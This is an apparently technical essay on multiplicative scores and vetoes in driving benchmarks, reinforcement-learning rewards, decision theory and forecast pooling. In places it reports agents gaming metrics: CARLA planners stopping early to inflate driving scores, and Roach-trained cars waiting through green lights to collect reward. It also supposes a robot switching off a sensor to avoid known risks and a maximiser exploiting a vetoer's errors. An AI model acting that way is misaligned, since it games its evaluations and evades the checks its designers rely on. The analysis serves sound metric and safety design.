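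The same paper gives the average length of the validation routes as 12.39 km, which makes the threshold 0.922. The formula for $I$ also swaps the penalties for stop signs and emergency vehicles. The estimate of $I$, 0.43, is also the average penalty over the whole drive for a version of the planner that stopped early. If the estimate came from that average, the factor per kilometre would be nearer 0.5, and the best stopping point would be around 1.5 km. None of this changes the conclusion, because 0.5 is still far below the threshold.

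The formula also simplifies by treating the number of infractions as fixed, which makes the decay too steep. In practice the number varies, and the average of $0.6^n$ is higher than 0.6 raised to the average $n$. If collisions with vehicles happen independently at an average of one per kilometre, the expected penalty after a kilometre is $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, not 0.6. The best stopping point moves from 2.0 to 2.5 km, and stopping there still raises the expected score on longer routes.

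Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the prediction on the long validation routes, using a version of TransFuser++ that stops after about a kilometre. The table gives averages over all routes, and the last column shows an alternative score they propose.

| Planner | Training data | Route completed | Penalty | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, keeps driving | All towns | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
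| TransFuser++, stops early | All towns | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| TransFuser++, keeps driving | Test town withheld | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TransFuser++, stops early | Test town withheld | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite (rule-based) | – | 92.35% | 0.44 | 40.20 | 61.55 |

Stopping early multiplied the driving score by 5.3 in one case and 3.5 in the other, although the planner's driving had not improved.

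The third row also shows an effect opposite to the one in NAVSIM. Multiplying the average completion by the average penalty gives 5.0, but the driving score is only 1.08. The car collects the most infractions on the routes where it gets furthest, so the two factors are rarely high together. When the car always stops at about the same point, the factors are no longer linked, and $10.91 \times 0.34$ gives 3.71, almost exactly the published score.

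On the official test routes, the best entry that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed 18.1% of the distance and scored 6.9. They conclude that all the good entries were stopping early, whether deliberately or not. Low completion alone would be weak evidence of this, since a bad planner may get stuck. But the CARLA team confirmed the practice when it announced a new version of the leaderboard for March 2025, saying that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop.

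Short routes hide the problem. On a test with routes of about 150 metres, TransFuser++ scored 84.21.

### Two ways to remove the incentive

The normalised score that Zimmerlin and colleagues propose replaces the total penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

$$\widehat{\text{DS}}(x) = 100\,x\,I$$

If $I$ is constant, this rises in a straight line until the end of the route. Since $I$ is the total penalty raised to the power of one over the distance in kilometres, it is the geometric mean of the per-kilometre penalties. As with any geometric mean, each penalty has less effect as the number of factors grows. One collision with a pedestrian on a 10.295 km route multiplies the normalised score by $0.5^{1/10.295} = 0.93$, whereas it used to halve the score.

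Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest offsetting this by making the penalties harsher. In their results they multiply each one by 0.2, so the factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.1 before the root and 0.80 after it. This affects any comparison of their figures with the threshold. With the original penalties, PDM-Lite's average of 0.44 over 92% of the route works out at about 0.92 or 0.93 per kilometre, slightly above the threshold for either route length. With the harsher penalties, they list an $I$ of 0.65 for it, which looks far too low for it to gain from finishing the route.

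CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* took a different approach and replaced the product of penalties with

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

The coefficients $c_j$ are 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for a red light or an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for a stop sign. The driving score is still the completed percentage times $P$. The first infraction costs about the same as before, but later ones cost much less:

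| Infraction | One, version 2.0 | One, version 2.1 | Five, version 2.0 | Five, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but only the denominator is. If infractions add $k$ to the denominator per kilometre, the score after a fraction $x$ of the route is

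$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + kxL}$$

and its derivative, $100/(1 + kxL)^2$, is always positive. However badly the car drives, going further never lowers the score as long as it keeps driving equally badly.

The next table applies all three formulas to a car with an $I$ of 0.43 on a 10.295 km route. The example counts every infraction as a collision with a vehicle, which gives 1.65 collisions per kilometre. The normalised score uses the original penalties.

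| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Normalised | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 km | 3.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 10.295 km | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.7 |

Under version 2.1, driving the last stretch of more than five kilometres adds only half a point, because the extra collisions cancel out nearly all the extra distance. The normalised score rewards finishing much more, but 43 out of 100 is generous for a car with 17 collisions, so the harsher penalties are necessary.

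Both repairs rely on a constant rate of infractions, so a car that detects a dangerous stretch ahead may still gain by stopping. Suppose it has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without an infraction. Stopping there scores 90 under either formula. If the last kilometre would bring three collisions with vehicles, finishing scores $100 \times 0.6^{3/10} = 85.8$ under the normalised score and $100/3.1 = 32.3$ under version 2.1. Under version 2.1, a 25% chance of a single collision is enough to make stopping better. CARLA's statement that early stopping will no longer work is therefore too strong. The old formula rewarded it on almost any long route, though, while the new one does so only when the car predicts more frequent infractions ahead.

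### Penalties that apply only to the current step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every moment of the drive, not only a score at the end. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, designed one from the same two ingredients as the driving score. The reward at time step $t$ is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step. Each $p_t$ is a soft penalty, which equals 1 unless the car is breaking a rule such as the speed limit. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. $T$ is 1 if the drive ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise.

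In CARLA's old driving score, a collision reduces the credit for the whole route, including the part the car has already driven well. In CaRL, a soft penalty reduces only the credit for progress the car makes while it is breaking the rule. Ending the drive works like a gate on later credit, so the car keeps what it has earned but earns nothing more.

This removes the reason to stop early. Suppose a car has completed half the route and has 50 points. Under the old driving score, it would lose 20 points for hitting a vehicle. Under CaRL's reward, it would lose 1 point and the chance of further progress, which it would also lose by stopping. If the car is obeying the soft rules, driving on gives a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the chance of crashing within the next 1% of the route is below one half.

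Jaeger and colleagues keep the soft penalties above 0 for rules that an inexperienced car can't avoid breaking, such as those on comfort. A penalty of 0 would leave the car with no reward early in training, and so nothing to learn from. They also keep the penalty $T$ small, because a large one would teach an inexperienced car not to start driving.

Many earlier designs added up separate rewards for speed, position and orientation. One of these, from a planner called Roach, rewards the car for standing still at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars learned to wait through the green phase as well, to collect the reward for the next red light. CaRL gives no reward for standing still, and at most 100 points for the whole route.

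They trained planners with both rewards and measured the driving score on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. The result depended on the batch size, which is the number of samples behind each update of the planner:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small batch, the sum did better because its separate rewards give the car more guidance at each moment. With the large batch, the Roach planner got stuck at a poor solution in which the car often didn't drive. Large batches let many computers train one planner together. This allowed Jaeger and colleagues to increase the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples, which raised CaRL's driving score from 31 to 64.

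The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying, because Roach's reward also includes hints from a rule-based planner about the right speed and position, and CaRL's doesn't. The driving score is a fairer measure on the short routes than on the long ones, because stopping early on a 2 km route raises the score only if the penalty factor per kilometre is below $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61.

CaRL's score of 64 is 42 points higher than Roach's and 57 points higher than that of Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning planner. The rule-based PDM-Lite scores 73 on the same routes, but it gets information about upcoming situations that a real car would not have. Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL, with few changes, in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, CaRL scored 91.3, which was 1.7 points more than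 the best earlier planner that learned from data. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, it scored 90.6 and the margin was 7.9 points.

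## Vetoes under uncertainty and measurement error

A simulator can determine exactly whether a car has hit someone, but a robot choosing a route has to estimate its scores before it sets off, and some estimates will be wrong. These errors affect a product of scores differently from a sum.

### Errors in the factors

For small errors $\Delta x_j$ in the factors, the log form of the weighted product gives

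$$\frac{\Delta W}{W} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \frac{\Delta x_j}{x_j}$$

The relative error in a multiplicative score is roughly the sum of the relative errors in its factors, each weighted by its exponent. In a plain product every exponent is 1, so three factors that are each 10% too high make the product 33% too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each of the three factors has a standard error of 10%, the product's is about 17% and the geometric mean's is about 6%. In a weighted sum the absolute errors add up, so an error of a given size in one factor changes the total by the same amount whether that factor's score is high or low.

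An error in one factor changes a product more when that factor is small. An error of 0.02 changes the product by about 2% if the true factor is 0.9, and by about 6% if it is 0.35. If the true factor is 0.02, the same error either doubles the product or reduces it to 0. Rounding alone can cause such an error. For example, a robot that rounds its scores to one decimal place turns every safety score below 0.05 into a veto.

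Route C beats route B under the product only while its safety score is above 0.343, so overestimating that score by 0.01 could produce the wrong choice. Under the arithmetic mean, C stays ahead of B until its safety score falls to 0.2. (This is partly luck, because the product happens to put the two routes almost level.)

Taking several readings helps, provided the robot averages them before combining them with the other scores. Suppose the true safety score is 0.1, the other two scores are 1, and the sensor reads 0 half the time and 0.2 the other half. Averaging the readings first gives the correct geometric mean, 0.464. Taking the geometric mean for each reading and then averaging gives only 0.292, because each false zero makes the combined score zero.

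### Mistaken vetoes

A gate can also wrongly return 0 for a sound option. If there are ten gates, each with a 2% chance of this error, and the errors are independent, a sound option passes all ten with probability $0.98^{10} = 0.817$, so the product rejects about 18% of sound options. If the errors always occur together, for instance because all ten gates rely on one camera that is blinded by glare, the product rejects only 2%.

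A weighted sum would keep one false zero from rejecting an option, but it would also let through an option with one true zero. Suppose a program screens 1,000 options, of which 50 are harmful. Each harmful option breaks one of the ten rules, and the relevant check catches the breach 90% of the time. The program can multiply the ten results, or add them and accept any option that scores at least 9.

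| Rule | Sound options rejected (of 950) | Harmful options accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of ten gates | 174 | 4 |
| Sum with a pass mark of 9 | 15 | 42 |

The product rejects about 158 more sound options and stops about 38 more harmful ones. It is the better screen if accepting a harmful option is more than about four times as bad as losing a sound one. A robot near pedestrians easily meets this condition, because if it loses a route it can usually take another that is nearly as good. The chance that the checks wrongly reject every sound route is 18% if there is only one and about 1 in 5,000 if there are five.

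The program could run every check twice and veto an option only when both results are 0. If the errors are independent, this cuts the share of sound options it rejects to 0.4%, but raises the number of harmful options it accepts from four to about nine. NAVSIM's filter, which excuses any violation that the human driver also committed, similarly removes false zeros but also some true ones.

Most of the zeros in this example are wrong. For any given check, only 5 of the 1,000 options involve a real breach. The check catches 4.5 of these on average and returns a false zero for about 20 other options, so a zero from one check means an 18% chance of a breach. Rejecting the option may still be right, since an 18% chance of hitting someone is far too high. But that decision is based on the size of the risk rather than on a certain breach, and a designer has to decide how a product score should treat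 risks.

### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose a coin flip decides whether an action scores (1, 0) or (0, 1) on two considerations. Both outcomes have a geometric mean of 0, so the expected geometric mean is 0. But the expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), whose geometric mean is 0.5. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares this flip with guaranteed scores just below (0.5, 0.5). An agent that takes the geometric mean of each outcome and then averages over outcomes picks the guaranteed scores, while an agent that averages the scores first picks the flip.

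With a weighted sum the order doesn't matter. The geometric mean is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[G(x)] \le G(\mathbb{E}[x])$$

and combining first never gives the higher number. The plain product can go either way. If the coin decides between (1, 1) and (0, 0), the expected product is 0.5, while the product of the expected scores is 0.25.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, recommend averaging each score across occasions before combining them when the agent will act many times and only the overall balance matters. They recommend combining the scores on each occasion before averaging when each occasion has to be balanced. If the scores are deliveries to two villages, and a coin decides each morning which village the robot serves, both villages do reasonably well over a year. If the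 scores are speed and safety, and the coin decides which one the robot achieves, every trip fails on one of them, however many trips it makes.

### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if it gave each outcome one number, its utility, and maximised the expected utility. An agent that combines each outcome's scores first, then averages over outcomes, does this with the geometric mean as the utility. An agent that averages each score over outcomes first, then combines the averages, breaks the axiom of independence. This axiom requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a gamble between X and some third outcome Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

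Let X be (0.4, 0.4), Y be (1, 0) and Z be (0, 1). The agent prefers X to Y because X has a geometric mean of 0.4 and Y has a geometric mean of 0. An even gamble between X and Z has expected scores of (0.2, 0.7), with a geometric mean of 0.37. An even gamble between Y and Z has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), with a geometric mean of 0.5. Mixing each option equally with Z therefore reverses the agent's preference.

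This can lead the agent to pay for an outcome it could have had for free. If it can have X or flip a coin between Y and Z, it flips the coin. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent then holds an outcome worth 0 and will pay a small fee to exchange it for X.

According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection to independence as a requirement of rationality is that it conflicts with some preferences that seem rational, such as those in a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options.

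### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for a different reason, fairness. In his model, an agent has several utility functions. It first averages each one over outcomes, then takes the weighted geometric mean of these expected values.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who make decisions as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would love that, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. The utilities below are invented to fit the story, with California worth 1 to Bob and 0.2 to Alice.

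| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Without the job, the couple would choose Boston. When the job is a possibility, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already gains so much from the plan. This breaks independence, since the chance of California is the same in both plans.

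If Bob's job offer then falls through, someone could invite the couple to pay a penny to move to Boston instead of Atlanta. Garrabrant answers the objection that they would pay by saying that they keep to the plan they made in advance. They still care how well Bob would have done if he had got the job, even though they now know he didn't. So they don't pay the penny, but only because they don't re-evaluate their options when they learn something. The agent with the coin can avoid its fee in the same way, by accepting whichever outcome the coin gives it.

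Several objections question whether the geometric rule is a theory of rational preference. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. On this view, the geometric rule is a way of settling disputes, like Nash's bargaining solution, and shouldn't be called a preference. Garrabrant could reply that Harsanyi's theorem assumes the group satisfies the independence axiom, which is the point in dispute.

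Others say Bob should compensate Alice, which could leave both better off than the agreed plan. Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is available for a decision this large. If it is, he agrees the couple should maximise the sum and make a side payment.

A third response keeps the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after missing out on California" can have a different utility from plain "Atlanta", and the couple's choices then fit expected utility. But with detailed enough descriptions, the axiom permits any pattern of choices, so it constrains little. Brown's defence of adding moral considerations has the same weakness.

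The objection that seems hardest to answer is about fairness. If the offer falls through, Bob has lost the job he wanted and also has to live in Atlanta, with a utility of 0.1. Someone who cares how people's lives turn out would give him Boston. Averaging first is fair about chances, which suits cases where only chances can be shared. If two neighbours each have a project that needs 60% of a field they own together, at least one project must fail, so every outcome has a product of 0. A coin flip gives each of them an even chance, but only an agent that averages first would score it above 0.

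### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a separate reward for each consideration, or for each person it serves. Researchers often combine these rewards with Nash welfare, the geometric mean of what each person gets over an episode, such as a working day. Fan and colleagues calculate Nash welfare for each episode before averaging across episodes, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode.

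This makes the agent's best action depend on what has already happened. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, chance gives a reward of 1 to one of $n$ people, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except one person it chooses. If the agent remembers who got the first reward, it leaves that person out, and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that looks only at the current state has to guess, and it guesses correctly with probability $1/n$. A wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0, so the agent's expected Nash welfare is $1/n$.

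It also makes the best policy hard to compute. Fan and colleagues show that dividing indivisible goods is a special case of the problem, in which each state is an item and each action gives it to one person. Beyond a certain accuracy, approximating the division with the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. An efficient method exists when the agent averages first and may randomise.

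Fan and colleagues' own algorithm keeps a running total of each person's rewards. At every step, it adds the expected rewards from each action to these totals and picks the action with the highest Nash welfare. In a simulated taxi service, this achieved higher Nash welfare than any weighted sum, which always neglected some of the passengers. In another simulation, the agent collected gold, gems and swords. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, an agent using a weighted sum switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance. To cope with zeros, they add a small constant to each total before taking logs, as in Fain's earlier work on public goods. The results are then no longer exactly independent of units, and the effect may be noticeable when several totals are zero.

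Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, later gave an algorithm that provably comes close to the best policy when the number of separate rewards is fixed and the combining rule is smooth. Without smoothness, a tiny change in one reward could change the combined score a lot. The geometric mean has this problem near zero, where moving from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01) raises it from 0 to 0.1.

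Researchers still disagree about the order. *FairDICE* (2025) averages first, and so does *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a different welfare function and argues that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a small example in which the two orders lead to different behaviour:

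| Order | Best policy | Product of the expected rewards | Expected log of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | Even mix of actions 1 and 3 | 25 | log 9 |
| Combine first | Action 2 | 16 | log 16 |

Tofallis's three job candidates give the same numbers. A coin flip between the two extreme candidates, (9, 1) and (1, 9), has expected scores of (5, 5), while the balanced candidate scores (4, 4). Kim and colleagues propose a general form that allows both steps. A first function converts each episode's rewards into one or more utilities, the agent averages these over episodes, and a second function combines the averages. Garrabrant's rule also has this form.

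Averaging first is the only method that can be fair when the same people take part in many episodes and their luck evens out, but other methods can be fair when each person gets only one episode, as with a course of medical treatment.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, which is to combine the rewards at every time step and add up the results. With Nash welfare, a taxi that carries one passenger at a time would score 0 at every step, however fairly the driver takes turns, because everyone else gets a reward of 0.

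Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that combines rewards over whole episodes has to know its past rewards even after training ends. In their example, chance gives the agent (4, 0) or (0, 4), and it can then add (4, 0) or (0, 4). They score episodes by the minimum, but the geometric mean gives the same figures. An agent that sees its first reward always reaches (4, 4) and scores 4. One that doesn't see it ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8) half the time and averages 2, so it should take a safe alternative worth (3, 3) if there is one. This could happen to a robot trained in a laboratory with motion sensors and thermal cameras, which it may lose once deployed. Replacing the sensors with a learned model of the rewards wouldn't help here, because the model would predict the average, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent had received. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training with the modelled rewards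 from the start if the real ones will be missing later.

### Products over time

A product can also run over time steps. *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (Yao and Sun, 2020) studies an agent whose rewards at successive steps multiply. When outcomes are certain, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logs. When outcomes are uncertain, maximising the expected product and maximising the expected log can favour different plans. Suppose one plan always ends with a product of 0.37, and another ends with 1 or 0.135 with equal probability. The average log is about −1 for both plans, but the average product is 0.37 for the first and 0.57 for the second. An agent that maximises the expected product chooses the second plan, while one that maximises the expected log is indifferent.

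In the control problem that Yao and Sun solve, the best policy does not depend on how noisy the system is when rewards are added, but it does when they are multiplied. They also show that maximizing a product can approximate maximizing a sum. If each step's reward is $e^{\kappa R}$ with a very small $\kappa$, it is approximately $1 + \kappa R$, and the product of these rewards is approximately 1 plus $\kappa$ times the sum of the $R$s.

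Products over many steps are especially vulnerable to zeros. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among treatments of unknown quality, one patient at a time, and evaluates it by the geometric mean of all patients' scores. Earlier work first averaged each patient's score over possible runs of the algorithm, then took the geometric mean. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between a perfect treatment and a worthless one for the first patient, then uses the perfect one for the other 99. Averaging first gives $0.5^{1/100} \approx 0.993$. But in half of the runs the first patient's zero reduces the geometric mean to 0, so taking the geometric mean within each run and then averaging over runs gives 0.5.

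Ghosh proves that no algorithm can learn well by the stricter measure if some treatment may be worth exactly 0, because trying that treatment once makes the score 0. The proofs therefore assume a floor above 0. With a floor of 0.01 in the example, the average over runs is 0.977. Even the stricter measure multiplies the treatments' average success rates, not individual patients' outcomes. If it multiplied outcomes, with 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure, a single failure would make the score 0.

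An investor's final wealth is a product, because each year's return multiplies it. The Kelly criterion, a well-known rule for sizing bets, maximises the expected log of final wealth, not expected final wealth as Ghosh states. Take a bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time, and after ten rounds has on average 6.2 times the original sum, but is bankrupt with a probability of 99.4%. The Kelly rule stakes 20% each time and never goes bankrupt, because the log of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of bankruptcy would make the expected log minus infinity.

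### Absolute prohibitions

The Kelly rule vetoes any bet that might end in ruin. Averaging over possible outcomes, whether before or after taking the geometric mean, vetoes only certain ruin. Suppose a route is perfect except for a 1% chance of a collision, which would make its safety score 0. Its expected geometric mean is 0.99, and the geometric mean of its expected scores is 0.997. By either method, it beats a route that is certain to score 0.98 on everything.

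Averaging the logs would turn any chance of a collision into a veto. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the robot could never leave, and standing still on a pavement isn't perfectly safe either. Moral philosophers know this as a problem for absolutism, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. Forbidding any act that might kill an innocent person would rule out driving to the shops, but forbidding only acts that are sure to kill one would permit a 99% risk.

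The natural way to handle uncertainty is to apply a veto only when the probability of a violation reaches a threshold. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) objects that such a rule can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. In its example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Suppose shooting is permissible if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose two skiers each threaten a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

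The same thing happens to a robot with a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of hitting someone per trip. If each trip has a chance of 0.0009, every trip is permissible, but the chance of at least one collision over 1,000 trips is 59%. A defender of thresholds can reply that the rule applies to each act separately, and that two permissible acts needn't make a permissible pair. For example, it may be fine to take either of the last two slices of cake, but not both. But taking one slice is what makes taking the other impermissible, whereas shooting one skier changes nothing about the other.

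*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute constraints for AI systems and tries to avoid these problems. The main argument for such vetoes is that they guard against the worst errors in the rest of the calculation. If a system calculates that killing millions of people would be best, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that the killing is right.

Under Barrington's rule, the system first works out how seriously each option can be expected to violate the system's duties, for instance the expected number of people it would kill. It then rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of some unit, keeps the options with the lowest result, and breaks ties by expected value. With a unit of 0.05, a 1% chance of killing one person counts as 0.01 and rounds to 0, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people counts as 10, which is too much for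 any benefit to justify. A simple threshold on probability would treat these two risks alike.

This is strict priority with safety sorted into levels, and it gives sensible results when every option is dangerous. If one option has a 30% chance of killing someone and another has a 30.1% chance but would cure billions of headaches, both risks round to 0.3 and the second option is chosen. Near the boundary between levels, though, 0.0249 rounds to 0 and 0.0251 rounds to 0.05, so a difference of 0.0002 can outweigh any benefit. Barrington accepts this because a constraint that a large enough benefit could always override would not be absolute.

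An agent can still get round the rule by splitting up a risk. If each of a hundred acts has a 1% chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to 0. Barrington suggests using a smaller unit once the agent has already taken some risks. This would stop a single robot, but not a company that sends out 1,000 robots for one trip each, so the limit would have to cover the fleet. Barrington's suggestion also counts risks that are over. After 500 trips without a collision, we know that those trips killed nobody, and a rule that still counts them is based on what might have happened, which Alice and Bob also care about. A designer who evaluated the whole plan of 1,000 trips in advance would at least know its total risk.

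The rounding rule also breaks the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence: if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you ought to do it when you don't know. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Pulling the trigger kills Amber and saves many other people if the loaded chamber is in line, and otherwise only frightens her. If Ronnie knew that the gun would fire, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger, and if he knew that it wouldn't, he would have no reason to pull it. But he doesn't know, so he faces a 1% risk of killing her. The rule rounds that risk to 0, so under the rule he ought to pull the trigger because of the expected lives saved.

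Barrington replies that arguments against such agents show only that they end up with worse outcomes, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. This defends Ronnie's refusal to kill Amber knowingly, but it doesn't address what happens if he can look into the chamber first. Once he looks, he won't pull the trigger whatever he sees, so if he thinks pulling it is best, he will prefer not to look. A robot with the same rule could have a reason to switch off a sensor that would turn a small risk into a known one. Its designer would need to add a duty not to avoid information.

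One architecture that Barrington suggests has two parts, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that refuses those with unacceptable risks. The maximiser should learn to avoid proposals that the vetoer would refuse, but it may also learn which bad proposals the vetoer accepts. In the earlier example with ten gates, each harmful option had about an 8% chance of passing. If the agent took an accepted option at random, it would choose a harmful one about once in 190 times. If the maximiser scores the 50 harmful options highest and the agent takes the highest-scoring option that passes, it chooses a harmful one 99% of the time, because at least one of the 50 almost always passes. A veto with a given error rate therefore protects much less against an agent that searches for the highest score than against one that chooses at random.

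### Pooled forecasts

The same arithmetic applies when several people's probabilities have to become one. A linear pool takes their weighted average. A geometric pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for the event and of those against it, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

$$p = \frac{\prod_i p_i^{\,w_i}}{\prod_i p_i^{\,w_i} + \prod_i (1 - p_i)^{w_i}}$$

Here $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s probability, and the weights add up to 1. The pool's odds, $p/(1-p)$, are the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' odds.

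An advantage of pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds is that forecasters can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same result, as long as they agree on what the evidence means. By Bayes' rule, the evidence then multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it multiplies their geometric mean by that number too. With a linear pool, which averages the probabilities, the order can change the result. For example, if two forecasters at 50% and 10% see evidence that multiplies the odds by 9, they move to 90% and 50%, an average of 70%. If they pool first, they start at 30% and end at 79%. The geometric pool gives 75% either way.

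But one forecaster who says 0 forces the geometric pool to 0. Suppose three forecasters give 60%, 70% and 80%, and a fourth gives a very low figure. With equal weights, the results are:

| Fourth forecast | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 53% | 16% |
| 0 | 53% | 0 |

The fourth forecaster can move the geometric pool a long way by choosing between probabilities that nobody could distinguish by experience. If that forecaster says 0%, the pooled probability is 0 and no later evidence can raise it, because multiplying odds of 0 by any number gives 0. If another forecaster says 100%, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

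The veto is right if the fourth forecaster has a proof that the event is impossible. More often, a zero means "very unlikely" or comes from rounding, and whoever runs the pool should replace it with a small positive floor. They should choose the floor carefully, because the table shows that floors of 1% and 0.01% produce quite different results.

A zero in a forecast isn't necessarily cautious, either. If four engineers estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse and one of them writes 0, the geometric pool of their estimates is 0, whatever the other three have found.

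## Multiplied rewards in reinforcement learning

A program that chooses among fixed options only needs scores that rank them correctly. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and the agent also has to learn from it how to improve, so a scoring rule that ranks finished behaviour well can still be hard to learn from.

### Learning signals under sums and products

Suppose an agent's behaviour depends on a number $\theta$, such as one of the adjustable values in a neural network, and training moves $\theta$ in whichever direction raises the reward. If the agent's scores are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then

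$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_{j} w_j r_j = \sum_j w_j \frac{dr_j}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\prod_{j} r_j = \sum_j \Bigl(\prod_{i \neq j} r_i\Bigr) \frac{dr_j}{d\theta}$$

In the sum, an improvement in score $j$ is multiplied by $w_j$, however badly the agent is doing on everything else, while in the product it is multiplied by all the other scores.

Suppose the delivery robot divides its practice between speed, which it learns easily, and safety, which is harder. If it spends a share $x$ of the time on speed, it reaches a speed score of $x$ and a safety score of $0.2(1 - x)$. The sum of the two, $0.2 + 0.8x$, is largest at $x = 1$, so the robot practises only speed and its safety score is 0. Changing the weights doesn't produce a balance, because of the linearity trap. The robot practises only speed until safety has five times the weight, and only safety above that. The product, $0.2x(1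 - x)$, is largest at $x = 1/2$, where its derivative, $0.2(1 - 2x)$, is zero. A robot rewarded with the product therefore splits its practice equally and reaches 0.5 on speed and 0.1 on safety. The split would be the same if safety were ten times harder to learn, because changing the factor of 0.2 only scales the whole product.

Multiplying scores works poorly when several of them are low at once. The table gives the derivative of the reward with respect to a high score and with respect to a low one.

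| Scores | Which score improves | Arithmetic mean | Plain product | Geometric mean | Log of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | A 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | The 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 100 |
| 0.9, 0.01, 0.01 | The 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 0.01, 0.01 | A 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 1.5 | 100 |

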